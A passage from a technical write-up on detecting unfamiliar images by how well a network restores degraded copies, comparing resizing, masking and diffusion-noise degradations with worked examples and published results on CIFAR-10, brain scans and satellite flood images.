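Suppose the familiar image has E = 2 and D = 4, and the unfamiliar one has E = 3.5 and D = 2.5. With λ = 0.5 they score 4 and 4.75, which is the wrong order. With λ = 1 both score 6, and with λ = 2 they score 10 and 8.5. Raising λ further doesn't change the order, because the familiar image has the larger D. One would therefore expect a flat curve if file size already decides the order of most pairs.

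Ranking the images by D alone would show how much the network contributes, but Zeng and Liu did not report that score. The closest substitute comes from Serrà and colleagues, who ranked images by full PNG size and treated larger files as more familiar. Their ranking has an average AUROC of 0.901 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CelebA and Constant, compared with 0.909 for ER. The network appears to add very little on these sets, although the test images were not identical and D is the drop in file size rather than the full size.

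The main exception is Noise, where ranking by file size gives an AUROC of 0 and ER scores 1. Serrà and colleagues did not test LSUN, but even a perfect score on it would raise the average for file size over all seven sets to only 0.787, below ER's 0.886. Ranking by file size therefore cannot fully explain ER's average.

The rule about negative E could explain the difference if the network makes noise worse. If the λ term applies only when E is positive, a large λ puts images that the network made worse at the bottom and orders the rest largely by file size. The network then affects the ranking mainly through whether it improved on the degraded copy.

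The result for LPIPS also suggests that many images were scored without the complexity term. File size alone would average an AUROC of at least 0.644 over the seven sets, even if it scored 0 on LSUN, but LPIPS averaged only 0.507. Zeng and Liu suspect that the VAE's restorations were often further from the original than the degraded copies were. If so, many images would have lost the complexity term and kept only an uninformative E.

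Li and colleagues deal with noise by changing the complexity measure. They count how many components (singular values) are needed to approximate an image to a fixed accuracy, and compare this number n with a typical value n_id for familiar images:

C(x) = n / n_id if n is below n_id, and (2n_id − n) / n_id otherwise

If n_id is 20, an image that needs 20 components gets a value of 1, and images that need 10 or 30 get 0.5. A uniform image that needs one component gets 0.05, and noise that needs 40 gets 0. Unlike the drop in file size, this measure can mark both very simple and very complex images as unfamiliar, without relying on a network to recognise the noise.

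The code that Zeng and Liu released would make the missing control easy to run on ER. The control would rank the same images by D alone, and then by D with the rule for negative E. If D alone matched ER on a set, the network would be unnecessary there. If only the version with the rule matched ER, the sign of E would matter but not its size. If ER beat both, the amount of improvement would add information beyond D and the sign of E.

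The control would be especially useful when CelebA is the familiar set. Portraits often have large smooth areas, so they may compress better than photographs of plants or patterned surfaces. If so, the complexity term would make the unfamiliar images look more familiar, and the average of 0.986 would be much stronger evidence for restoration than the CIFAR-10 results.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, a fairer test would use unfamiliar images of similar complexity. Serrà and colleagues ranked images by PNG size, treating larger files as unfamiliar, and got an AUROC of 0.483 on CIFAR-100, 0.452 on FaceScrub (another set of faces) and 0.548 on TinyImageNet. File size barely distinguishes these sets from CIFAR-10, so a high AUROC for ER would have to come mainly from the network. FaceScrub would be the clearest choice because CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet share some kinds of animals and vehicles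 with CIFAR-10.

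## How the choice of degradation changes detection

Zeng and Liu's main results use copies degraded by nearest-neighbour resizing. With three other kinds of degradation, ER's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was between 0.02 and 0.19 lower. The degradation affects the score because it determines what the network has to fill in and sets the starting error that the network has to improve on.

### One small grid, degraded four ways

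The grid below shows 4 × 4 brightness values. Darker and brighter pixels alternate, and the right half is 20 units brighter than the left. Each degraded copy keeps four of the sixteen numbers. The error is the mean squared difference from the original.

| Version | Rows 1 and 3 | Rows 2 and 4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20, 60, 40, 80 | 60, 20, 80, 40 | 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour, factor 2 | 20, 20, 40, 40 | 20, 20, 40, 40 | 800 |
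| Bilinear, factor 2 | 40, 45, 55, 60 | 40, 45, 55, 60 | 412.5 |
| 75% mask, black gaps | 20, 0, 40, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2,750 |
| 75% mask, mid-grey gaps | 20, 50, 40, 50 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 375 |

The nearest-neighbour copy keeps only the top-left pixel of each 2 × 2 block. It preserves the step in brightness but loses the alternating pattern, and it is too dark because those pixels all happen to be dark. Bilinear shrinking replaces each block with its average, 40 on the left and 60 on the right, and enlarging then spreads the step over several pixels. This copy also loses the pattern, but its overall brightness is right, so its error is about half as large.

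The masked copies keep the same four pixels as the nearest-neighbour copy. All three give the same information to a network that is told which pixels are real, yet their errors are 800, 2,750 and 375. A mask could also hide whole patches. If it left only the top-left 2 × 2 block, the copy would show the pattern perfectly but nothing of the brighter right half.

The table leaves out the β-VAE because the degraded copy it makes would depend on its training images. With β = 10, its code keeps the details that correct the most pixels at once, so it should preserve large areas of colour in a photograph better than fine textures and small edges.

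Details that all the training images share are an exception, because the decoder can add them without using the code. A β-VAE trained on familiar images may therefore give an unfamiliar image some familiar features before the restoring network receives it.

### Two uses of the β-VAE

Zeng and Liu used a β-VAE in two ways. In the first, it created the degraded copies by blurring each image, and a separate VAE learned to undo the blur. This gave an average AUROC of 0.821. In the second, their test of reused encoders, the β-VAE's encoder only compressed copies that were already degraded, and the average AUROC was 0.864.

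Harvey, Naderiparizi and Wood (2021), in *Conditional Image Generation by Conditioning Variational Auto-Encoders*, kept a VAE's pretrained decoder and trained a new encoder to complete photographs with missing regions. They warn that this may work less well for super-resolution. A decoder trained on ImageNet also worked for several other photo collections, which is useful for completing pictures, but a detector needs a decoder that does worse on unfamiliar images.

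Losing detail can also harm a detector that uses the VAE's own likelihood. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) describes a VAE, trained with β = 1 on images of clothing, that reconstructed images too poorly to detect MNIST digits. Retraining it with β = 0.1 fixed the problem.

### Why bilinear copies did worst

The table gives ER's average AUROC over the seven unfamiliar sets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set.

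| Degraded copy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour, factor 4 | 0.886 |
| 75% mask | 0.865 |
| β-VAE reconstruction, β = 10 | 0.821 |
| Bilinear, factor 4 | 0.696 |

Zeng and Liu used the best-performing setup they found for each method, so a poor choice of settings probably doesn't explain the result for bilinear resizing. The average gap of 0.190 over seven sets adds up to 1.33. AUROC can't fall by more than 1 on a single set, so bilinear resizing must have done worse on at least two.

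Zeng and Liu attribute the difference to how much each method damages the image. Nearest-neighbour resizing leaves a coarse mosaic, which they consider a greater loss than a smooth blur. This fits their argument that familiar and unfamiliar inputs become more alike as they lose information. But both methods reduce each colour channel from 1,024 values to 64, so the nearest-neighbour copy may be further from the original even though it contains as many values as the blurred one.

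Another possible explanation is that a bilinear copy leaves the VAE little error to remove. This is an inference that Zeng and Liu did not test. Suppose the VAE recovers the step in the grid but not the pattern, and returns 40, 40, 60, 60 in every row. Its error is 400. E is then 400 if the VAE started from the nearest-neighbour copy but only 12.5 if it started from the bilinear copy, although the output is the same. VAEs tend to produce blurry images, and a bilinear copy is already blurry. If E is close to zero for most familiar images, small differences decide the ranking. E would also fall below zero for many images, which might then lose the complexity term.

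The complexity term may also be weaker for the bilinear copy. If we use the number of runs of equal values as a stand-in for file size, each row has four runs in the original grid, two in the nearest-neighbour copy and four in the bilinear copy. The count therefore drops by two per row for nearest-neighbour and not at all for bilinear. PNG compresses smooth gradients better than a count of runs suggests, so the real difference between the two methods should be smaller.

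Results from a different kind of network partly support the idea that the room for improvement varies with the type of degradation. In *Cold Diffusion*, Bansal, Borgnia and colleagues (2022) trained networks to undo several kinds of damage and measured the root-mean-square error before and after restoration. On CIFAR-10, restoration reduced the error from 0.136 to 0.071 for blurred images and from 0.143 to 0.063 for images with masked regions, but raised it slightly, from 0.146 to 0.152, for images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels and enlarged again.

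These networks therefore had plenty of room to improve on the blurred copies. But the images were blurred at full size, which preserves faint traces of detail that shrinking destroys, and the networks did not have to pass everything through a code of 100 numbers. The experiment also did not test detection. Measuring E on held-back CIFAR-10 photographs for each of Zeng and Liu's degradations would check the inference directly. If it is right, E should be near zero for bilinear copies and clearly positive for nearest-neighbour ones.

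### How many pixels to keep

With nearest-neighbour resizing, a scale factor of S keeps one pixel in S². Zeng and Liu compared four factors on CIFAR-10.

| Scale factor | Pixels kept out of 1,024 | Share kept | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 1/4 | 0.844 |
| 4 | 64 | 1/16 | 0.886 |
| 8 | 16 | 1/64 | 0.846 |
| 16 | 4 | 1/256 | 0.780 |

If the degraded copy loses too little information, the network can restore much of the image from nearby pixels, whatever kind of image it is, so unfamiliar images improve almost as much as familiar ones. The starting error is also small, which limits how much E can differ between the two.

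If the copy loses too much information, the network cannot restore familiar images either. A factor of 4 would reduce the small grid to a single pixel with brightness 20, and the resulting flat copy has an error of 1,400. With so little information, the network might return a uniform grey of 50, which has an error of 500, so E is 900. That is more than twice the 400 from the factor-2 copy, although the output contains neither the step nor the pattern. E mostly reflects the copy's large error and the contrast of the original.

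At a factor of 16, the degraded copy of a CIFAR-10 photograph is four flat squares and makes a very small PNG file, so the drop in file size is almost the same as the original's file size. By Serrà and colleagues' figures, detection using the original's file size alone would average between 0.644 and 0.787. The score of 0.780 at this factor is therefore weak evidence that the network still contributes anything.

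The best factor probably depends on image size, but Zeng and Liu compared factors only on CIFAR-10. For CelebA, they used a factor of 8, which keeps 256 pixels per image, four times as many as a factor of 4 keeps in a CIFAR-10 image.

### A quarter of the pixels, kept in two ways

A scale factor of 2 and a 75% mask both keep a quarter of the pixels. The scale factor of 2 averaged 0.844 and the mask 0.865, so the share of pixels kept does not determine the result by itself. But the difference adds up to only 0.147 over seven sets, and one set could account for all of it.

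How to interpret the comparison depends on the mask. The paper gives the 75% ratio but does not specify whether the mask hides single pixels or whole patches, or which value fills the gaps. The instructions released with Zeng and Liu's code refer readers to a separate masking function. If the mask hides single pixels, the two inputs contain similar information and differ mainly in what fills the gaps. If it hides patches, the network must fill much larger gaps, although the remaining patches keep their full detail.

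The fill value matters because it changes the starting error. If a mask hides a random 75% of the pixels and fills them with the value f, the expected squared error is

0.75 × ( (m − f)² + s² )

where m is the image's mean brightness and s² is its variance. With black gaps (f = 0), the mean brightness contributes 2,700 for an image with m = 60 and 24,300 for one with m = 180. The brighter image can therefore get a much higher E just because black was a worse guess for its missing pixels. Digits on a black background would lose little and get a low E, which is correct if the familiar images are CIFAR-10 photographs. Cross-entropy should weaken this effect.

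Black gaps are also ambiguous, because a black pixel in the input may be missing or may be black in the original image. Harvey and colleagues avoid this by giving the network the mask as an extra input channel.

### Where the missing pixels are

In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared mask patterns while keeping the rest of the method fixed. A diffusion model trained on familiar images fills in the masked part of a new image and leaves the rest unchanged. The score is the median LPIPS distance between the original and ten such reconstructions.

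Most of the masks are checkerboards that hide half the patches in a grid. On a 32 × 32 image, an 8 × 8 checkerboard has patches of 4 × 4 pixels. An alternating checkerboard swaps the hidden and visible patches at each attempt, so two attempts hide every patch once. The table gives the AUROC for three pairs of datasets, with the familiar one first. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

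| Mask | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, SVHN | MNIST, KMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating checkerboard, 4 × 4 | 0.594 | 0.987 | 0.923 |
| Alternating checkerboard, 8 × 8 | 0.607 | 0.992 | 0.984 |
| Alternating checkerboard, 16 × 16 | 0.597 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Fixed checkerboard, 8 × 8 | 0.601 | 0.990 | 0.974 |
| Random patches, half hidden | 0.591 | 0.990 | 0.912 |
| Centre square, a quarter hidden | 0.570 | 0.978 | 0.479 |

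The choice of mask hardly matters on house numbers, where every pattern has an AUROC of at least 0.978, but it matters a great deal on handwriting. There, the centre square's AUROC is close to chance, even though it hides only half as many pixels as the checkerboards. Handwritten characters are usually in the middle of the image, so hiding the centre removes most of the character and leaves too little to determine which digit to restore. Masks made of small patches leave parts of every stroke visible.

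Large gaps worked slightly better for a model trained on faces. Liu and colleagues tested the model against ImageNet photographs, using 100 images from each set. The 8 × 8 checkerboard scored 0.991 with a single attempt, and the 4 × 4 checkerboard and the centre square scored slightly higher. The researchers suggest that faces are so regular that the model can fill a large gap convincingly, whereas it adds face-like features when it fills gaps in other photographs.

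Hiding the centre also worked best in *Learning by Erasing* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2022). Its network, trained on ImageNet, predicts an erased region from its surroundings. The detector measures how predictable the erased regions are in a group of ten test images and compares this with the familiar set. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the AUROC against CelebA was 99.9 per cent for erasing the centre, 58.7 for a side and 59.3 for a corner. Against SVHN, the figures were 99.3, 95.2 and 90.3. Judging ten images together is much easier than judging one, so these numbers are not comparable with ER's.

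Xing and colleagues also ran a kind of control that is missing for ER. They estimated how predictable the erased region was from the pixel values alone, without a network. Against CelebA, this gave 89.6 for the centre and about 51 for sides and corners. Against SVHN, it gave 100 for all three. The network therefore improved the detection of faces but was unnecessary for house numbers. Neither method worked well on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where the network reached 64.1 and the direct estimate 50.1.

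### Coarse noise and erased patches in brain scans

Researchers have compared degradations more thoroughly in brain imaging, where the aim is usually to find the lesion within a scan rather than to classify the whole image. Kascenas, Sanchez and colleagues (*The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection*, 2023) trained denoising autoencoders on scans or slices without visible lesions and varied only the noise. At test time, the network receives the scan without added noise, and pixels it changes a lot count as suspicious.

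The coarse noise came from drawing random values on a small grid, such as 16 × 16, and smoothly enlarging the grid to the size of the scan. The other types were Gaussian noise, which is independent for every pixel, and simplex noise, which mixes coarse and fine patterns. The measure of detection is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), calculated over pixels. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to a lesion, and recall is the share of lesion pixels that the detector flags. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of all pixels that belong to a lesion, which is usually far below 0.5.

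| Training noise | AUPRC, MRI (tumours) | AUPRC, CT (bleeding, strokes, tumours) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, per pixel | 0.325 | 0.233 |
| Simplex | 0.723 | 0.611 |
| Coarse | 0.833 | 0.693 |

Changing the noise more than doubled the AUPRC on both kinds of scan. An intermediate coarseness worked best, as an intermediate scale factor did for ER. Noise that varied from pixel to pixel and a single random value for the whole image both did much worse than the 16 × 16 grid. The strength of the noise mattered less than its coarseness.

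A likely reason is that a network can remove fine noise without having learned any anatomy. Averaging nine neighbouring pixels reduces the standard deviation of independent noise from 0.2 to 0.067. The same averaging barely changes coarse noise, whose random values are eight pixels apart in a 128 × 128 slice. To remove a coarse bright patch, the network must have learned how bright healthy tissue should be at that position, which also helps it remove a tumour.

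The trained network did only a little better on MRI than a very simple measure. Flagging the brightest pixels in one type of MRI image, where tumours tend to be bright, reached 0.798. File size came similarly close to the trained network in ER.

Erasing parts of the training scans had a smaller effect. *3-Dimensional Deep Learning with Spatial Erasing for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation* (Bengs, Behrendt and colleagues, 2021) trained VAEs on healthy brain scans and erased part of the input half the time. The erased part was one block, up to ten blocks, or part of one side of the brain, and it was filled with zeros or with noise drawn from the image's own pixel values. The table gives the three-dimensional VAE's Dice scores, which are twice the overlap between the flagged region and the true lesion, divided by the sum of their sizes.

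| Erased during training | Tumours, zeros / noise | Strokes, zeros / noise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.1% | 30.7% |
| One block | 29.2% / 30.1% | 31.5% / 32.7% |
| Up to ten blocks | 28.9% / 29.5% | 31.8% / 32.4% |
| One side of the brain | 28.5% / 29.0% | 31.0% / 33.1% |

Every option improved detection, but none was best on both datasets. Noise did better than zeros in 11 of 12 comparisons, including those with two-dimensional VAEs, usually by about a point or less. Bengs and colleagues think the extra variety in the noise helps training.

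The erased area has to match the lesion more closely when the detector also erases parts of the test scan. *Unsupervised Region-based Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI with Adversarial Image Inpainting* (2020) compared square windows with sides of 16, 32 and 64 pixels. The 32-pixel window did best, with a mean Dice score of 0.771, but the best size depended on the tumour. *AutoPaint* (2023) explains that a small window leaves part of the tumour visible, so the network can fill the gap with more tumour, while a large one also changes details of healthy tissue. The best radius for its circular windows was 27 for one type of tumour and 15 for the other.

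Kascenas and colleagues found no such dependence for training noise. They added artificial bright spheres 5 to 50 mm wide to CT scans, and the 16 × 16 noise worked best across the whole range. Their detector adds no noise to the test scan, so the noise doesn't have to cover the lesion. ER degrades the test image, as the window methods do, so its best scale factor may depend more on what the unfamiliar images look like.

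### Choosing without unfamiliar examples

An operator can detect some bad choices of degradation using only familiar images. If the network rarely improves on the degraded copies of held-back familiar images, E cannot work as intended, and the operator should try a different degradation or a stronger network. If the network restores these copies nearly perfectly, the task may be so easy that unfamiliar images will improve just as much.

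Choosing the degradation with the largest improvement would be a mistake, because the size of the improvement partly depends on how bad the starting point was. In the small grid, the output 40, 40, 60, 60 gives an E of 2,350 from the mask with black gaps, 400 from the nearest-neighbour copy and −25 from the mask with grey gaps, although the surviving pixels are the same in all three cases.

Another option is to choose the degradation using artificial anomalies. In Kascenas and colleagues' CT experiment, the same noise resolution worked best for artificial spheres and real lesions, so an operator without labelled lesions would have made the same choice. However, bright spheres look somewhat like bleeding, and a poor imitation could lead to the wrong choice. This approach still relies on an assumption about unfamiliar images, but makes it explicit. The validation AUROC that guided the choice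 in *SR-OOD* also requires some unfamiliar images, real or artificial.

Zeng and Liu recommend nearest-neighbour resizing as a general choice for different familiar sets. It is a sensible starting point because it is simple and had the best average. However, they compared the four degradations only on CIFAR-10 and with one VAE design. They also published only averages for the alternatives, so it is unclear whether another degradation does better on scenes or faces, where ER is weakest. For example, a degradation that raised the AUROC by 0.1 on both LSUN and CelebA but lowered it by 0.05 on each of the five easy sets would have a slightly lower average than nearest-neighbour resizing. It would still be the better choice for an operator who expects unfamiliar images as complex as the familiar ones.

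## Noise and masks in larger models, and why the error ordering can reverse

Zeng and Liu named diffusion models as a possible extension of Error Reduction (ER). A diffusion model is a network trained to remove random noise from images, so a detector can add noise to a new image, restore it with the network and measure how close the result is to the original. This takes more computation than Zeng and Liu's VAE, but diffusion models produce sharper images, and a single network can handle any amount of noise.

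### Restoring an image from noise

To make a training example, the computer scales down a familiar image x and adds noise:

y = a x + b n

Here n is a list of independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one for each value in the image. The constants a and b set the noise level, and in the most common design a² + b² = 1. Much of the image remains visible when a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, but little except noise remains when a = 0.1 and b = 0.995.

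The network receives y and the noise level, and predicts the noise. Removing the predicted noise n̂ gives an estimate of the image:

x̂ = (y − b n̂) / a

The error in this estimate, x̂ − x, equals (b/a)(n − n̂). Predicting the noise accurately therefore amounts to restoring the image accurately.

At high noise levels, a single step gives a blurry estimate because the network averages over the many images that could have produced the noisy image y. Running the network repeatedly and removing a little noise each time gives a sharp result. An image generator starts this process from pure noise, but a detector starts from a noisy copy of the test image, which keeps some of that image's structure.

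*Exploring Out-of-distribution Detection for Sparse-view Computed Tomography with Diffusion Models* (Demircan-Tureyen, Lucka and van Leeuwen, 2024) compares the noise to an autoencoder's bottleneck, since both limit how much information about the image gets through. The size of an autoencoder's code is fixed before training, but an operator can change the noise level at any time. The network restores every image well if there is too little noise, and if there is too much, it returns a realistic image that has little to do with the original, even a familiar one. Zeng and Liu faced the same trade-off when choosing a scale factor.

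### Combining several noise levels

Graham, Pinaya and colleagues (2023), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, avoid choosing one noise level by restoring each image from many. They measure the errors with both squared error and LPIPS. Errors at high noise levels are much larger than at low ones, so a plain average would mostly reflect the high levels. Graham and colleagues therefore convert each error to a Z-score, using the mean and standard deviation of the errors on held-out familiar images at the same noise level:

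Z = (error − mean) / standard deviation

The final score is the average Z, and a high value marks an image as unfamiliar. For example, the errors of familiar images might have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 at low noise, and mean 40 and standard deviation 10 at high noise.

| Image | Error, low noise | Error, high noise | Sum of errors | Average Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2 | 58 | 60 | 0.9 |
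| Unfamiliar, detailed | 4 | 45 | 49 | 2.25 |
| Unfamiliar, simple | 1 | 20 | 21 | −2 |

The sum of the errors ranks the detailed unfamiliar image as more familiar than the familiar one. The Z-scores correct this, but they do not help with the simple image, which is easier to restore than a typical familiar image at both noise levels.

Liu and colleagues' inpainting method hides parts of the image instead of adding noise to all of it. Masking is meant to move an image away from the familiar images, and the diffusion model is meant to move it back towards them. A familiar image should therefore end up close to where it started, while an unfamiliar one should not.

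Javid and colleagues compared both methods with their own detector, DUO. The table gives AUROCs and lists the familiar set first. The ImageNet photographs were 64 × 64 pixels.

| Familiar, unfamiliar | Graham and colleagues (noise) | Liu and colleagues (masks) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.944 | 0.821 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.601 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.642 | 0.834 |
| ImageNet, SVHN | 0.208 | 0.901 |
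| ImageNet, Textures | 0.570 | 0.486 |

Using a diffusion model is not enough to solve the harder pairs. The noise method scores 0.642 on CelebA, close to ER's 0.621, although the test images differ. The noise method also ranks house numbers as more familiar than ImageNet photographs in about 79% of pairs. Results also depend on the settings. Liu and colleagues had measured 0.992 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, far above the 0.821 in this comparison. The noise and mask methods are both slow, taking 3.6 and 191 seconds per image, while ER processes almost 187 images per second on Zeng and Liu's hardware.

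Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trace part of the problem to low noise levels. Faint noise is easier to recognise against a plain image, so simple images have small errors even when they are unfamiliar. A model trained on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST had smaller errors on MNIST digits than on clothing at low noise levels, but the order reversed at higher ones.

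Their correction subtracts the average error over all noise levels from the average error at low levels. An MNIST digit gets a low result because it is easy to restore at low noise but harder overall. The low levels serve the same purpose as Ren and colleagues' background model, without a second network. On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the AUROC rose from 0.784 with the overall error to 1.000 with the correction when the low levels covered the bottom third of the noise range or less.

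On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the detection score rose from 0.941 to as much as 0.964. The 0.941 is puzzling because Goodier and Campbell also report that CIFAR-10 photographs had a larger average error than SVHN images at every noise level. A detector that treats large errors as unfamiliar should have scored well below 0.5.

### Finding floods in satellite images

The best noise level also depends on what makes an image unfamiliar. *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (Le Bellier and Audebert, 2024) trained diffusion models only on satellite images of Germany and Louisiana taken before floods. One task was to separate images taken before and after the floods, and another was to separate images with and without a visible flood.

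Their main detector, ODEED, adds no random noise. It follows a differential equation, defined by the diffusion model, that gradually turns the image into a noise-like code, and then follows the equation back. With infinitely small steps, any image would return unchanged. ODEED takes only 20 steps, or five at low noise levels, so the result differs slightly from the original. It therefore relies on unfamiliar images accumulating larger numerical errors, whereas a detector that shrinks or masks the image removes information.

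| Method and distance | Before/after, Germany | Before/after, Louisiana | Visible flood, Germany | Visible flood, Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, squared error | 0.284 | 0.263 | 0.579 | 0.685 |
| One denoising step, squared error | 0.288 | 0.422 | 0.685 | 0.734 |
| One denoising step, LPIPS | 0.745 | 0.909 | 0.605 | 0.768 |
| ODEED, squared error | 0.656 | 0.690 | 0.836 | 0.869 |
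| ODEED, LPIPS | 0.879 | 0.945 | 0.753 | 0.641 |

With ODEED, LPIPS was better at separating before images from after images, and squared error was better at detecting visible floods. Squared error detected visible floods best at low noise and the before/after difference best at medium noise, while the reverse was true for LPIPS.

Le Bellier and Audebert suggest that this is because a flood often covers only part of an image, while images from before and after differ in their overall appearance. LPIPS changes little when only a small area changes, so it may need more noise to reveal a flood. They tuned the noise level on a validation set, which an operator who does not know what kind of change to expect would not have.

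Some of these scores may also depend more on how hard an image is to restore than on how unfamiliar it is. In a third task, the familiar images came from either Germany or Louisiana, and the unfamiliar ones came from the other region. One denoising step with squared error gave an AUROC of 0.863 when Germany was the familiar region and 0.335 when Louisiana was. One would expect this pattern if images of Louisiana were harder for both models to restore.

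Training on the test region also made little difference to the best before/after result. On Louisiana, ODEED with LPIPS scored 0.946 with a model trained on Germany and 0.945 with one trained on Louisiana. Familiarity with the region did help for visible floods there, where using the German model lowered ODEED's AUROC with squared error from 0.869 to 0.760.

### When the input is already damaged

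Most restoration scores need an intact image, which the detector degrades and then compares with the restoration. In some applications, the image is already damaged when it arrives. A computed tomography (CT) scanner measures X-rays passing through an object from many angles, and a computer combines the measurements into an image. Measuring from fewer angles lowers the radiation dose but leaves artefacts in the image.

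Demircan-Tureyen and colleagues studied this problem with simulated scans of handwritten digits. They trained each diffusion model on complete images of one digit (4, 7 or 8) and treated three similar-looking digits as unfamiliar. The test images came from scans at 4 to 18 angles.

Because a good restoration removes the artefacts, the distance between input and output can be large even for a familiar digit. This distance also depends on the number of angles, so no single threshold suits all scans.

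The researchers instead calculated the measurements the restored image would produce at the same angles and compared them with the real ones. They also tried guiding the diffusion model towards images that fit the measurements. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the nine pairs of digits, with scans from 4 to 6 angles.

| What the detector compares | Unguided restoration | Guided restoration |
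|---|---|---|
| Restored image with damaged input | 0.548 | 0.543 |
| Calculated with real measurements | 0.582 | 0.851 |

Neither change helped much alone, but together they worked well on most pairs. The main exception was a model trained on the digit 7, which could not detect the digit 1 as unfamiliar (0.493).

Guidance can also make the detector miss unfamiliar images, because good measurements let the model restore them accurately. With a model trained on the digit 4, the AUROC for the digit 7 was 0.896 with 4 to 6 angles but fell to 0.734 with 9 to 18 angles. The researchers propose giving the unguided error more weight when the measurements are far from the training average. This protects against such misses but lowers performance in some other cases.

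ER would have the same problem with such scans, because both of its errors are distances from the intact original, which the operator does not have.

### Masking as a test and masking as training

A detector can use masking in two ways. In the first, it masks the test image and scores the restoration. *Rethinking Polyp Segmentation from an Out-of-Distribution Perspective* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to find polyps, abnormal growths in the colon. The paper trains a masked autoencoder on 12,190 images of healthy colons. The autoencoder divides each image into 196 patches, hides 35% of them, encodes the rest and reconstructs the whole image. At test time, the difference between the image and its reconstruction gives an anomaly score for every pixel.

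Detection was best with 35% of the patches hidden, but masked autoencoders that prepare a network for classifying images work better with much more hidden. Ji and colleagues suggest that seeing more of each image helps the network learn what healthy tissue looks like.

They also standardise the code of each test image, using the mean and standard deviation of the codes of healthy images. On the harder images from the same source as the training data, this raised specificity, the share of healthy pixels that the detector leaves unflagged, from 73.9% to 80.2%. But specificity does not reflect how many polyps the detector misses. A measure of how well the flagged areas match the shape of the polyps rose only from 46.1% to 46.3%.

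The second approach uses masking only to train a network and takes the score from the network's features. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) call their version MOOD in *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*. The network first learns to predict hidden patches of images from ImageNet-21k, a very large photograph collection. It then trains on ImageNet-21k's category labels, and finally on those of the familiar set. MOOD scores a new image by the Mahalanobis distance between its features and those of familiar images, without restoring the image.

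With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, MOOD's AUROC averaged 0.997 on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and LSUN. Without the two rounds of training on labels, the average was 0.745, and the AUROC on SVHN was 0.622. Masked pretraining alone was therefore far from sufficient in this experiment.

*MOODv2* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) raises the concern that ImageNet-21k probably contains images like those in the unfamiliar sets used in the earlier tests, which would make detection easier. It therefore uses other unfamiliar sets and compares several kinds of pretraining. It also replaces the distance with a score that combines features and a classifier's outputs.

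On ImageNet, masked pretraining reached 0.957, 14.3 percentage points above the best result without it. On CIFAR-10 it reached 0.9998, but so did a network trained by comparing altered versions of images. Li and colleagues also restored some familiar and unfamiliar images and measured their distances from the originals, but only to motivate the approach. They did not test whether restoration errors can detect unfamiliar images, so their results support masking as a way to learn useful features.

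### How the error ordering can reverse

Javid and colleagues show that unfamiliar images can have a smaller average error than familiar ones, even if the network restores familiar images as well as possible. For squared error, the best restoration of a noisy image is the average of all the originals that could have produced it, weighted by their probability. Some error remains because the noise hides which original produced the noisy image. U_p denotes this unavoidable error, averaged over familiar images.

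A second network trained on unfamiliar images would be equally good at restoring them. It would also have an unavoidable error, U_q. The detector instead uses the network trained on familiar images, which adds a further error. This mismatch, M, is the average squared distance between the two networks' outputs for noisy unfamiliar images.

The two parts simply add up. For each noisy image, the second network's output is the average of the possible unfamiliar originals, so their deviations from it cancel out and leave no cross term. Subtracting the familiar error gives

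unfamiliar error − familiar error = (U_q − U_p) + M

M is a squared distance, so it is never negative, but the difference in brackets can have either sign. If unfamiliar images are much easier to restore, that difference can be negative enough to outweigh M, and the detector then ranks them as more familiar, on average, than the familiar images.

Suppose each image is a single number, and the familiar numbers, unfamiliar numbers and noise are all Gaussian with mean 0. The variance is 4 for familiar numbers, 1 for unfamiliar numbers and 1 for the noise. The best restoration of a noisy value y is then 0.8y for familiar numbers and 0.5y for unfamiliar ones.

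| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Unavoidable error, familiar (U_p) | 0.80 |
| Unavoidable error, unfamiliar (U_q) | 0.50 |
| Mismatch (M) | 0.18 |
| Detector's error on unfamiliar numbers (U_q + M) | 0.68 |
| Gap | −0.12 |

The unfamiliar numbers have the smaller error, even though the network was trained only on familiar ones. Moving their mean from 0 to 1 would raise their error to 0.72, still below the familiar numbers' 0.80. Their error becomes the larger one only when their mean is more than about 1.73 from zero. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that low variance affects likelihoods in the same way.

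ER's subtraction would not help in this example. The noisy copy has an average error of 1 for both kinds of number, so E averages 0.20 for familiar numbers and 0.32 for unfamiliar ones. An extension of ER to diffusion models would therefore need ER's complexity term or another correction to reverse this ranking.

The same thing happens with real images. Javid and colleagues used models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with SVHN as the unfamiliar set, and trained another model on SVHN to estimate U_q and M. SVHN's house numbers were so much easier to restore that the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the difference. The estimated parts added up to within 8.3% of the observed gap at every noise level they tested.

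A reversal can also occur when familiar images form separate groups. Suppose every familiar image is either −1 or 1, with equal probability, and every unfamiliar image is 0. Very strong noise hides which group an image came from, so the network returns about 0. Its squared error is about 1 for familiar images and 0 for unfamiliar ones. Making the noise very weak corrects the order, because the network then restores familiar images almost perfectly and moves unfamiliar ones to −1 or 1.

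### DUO adds a measure of sensitivity

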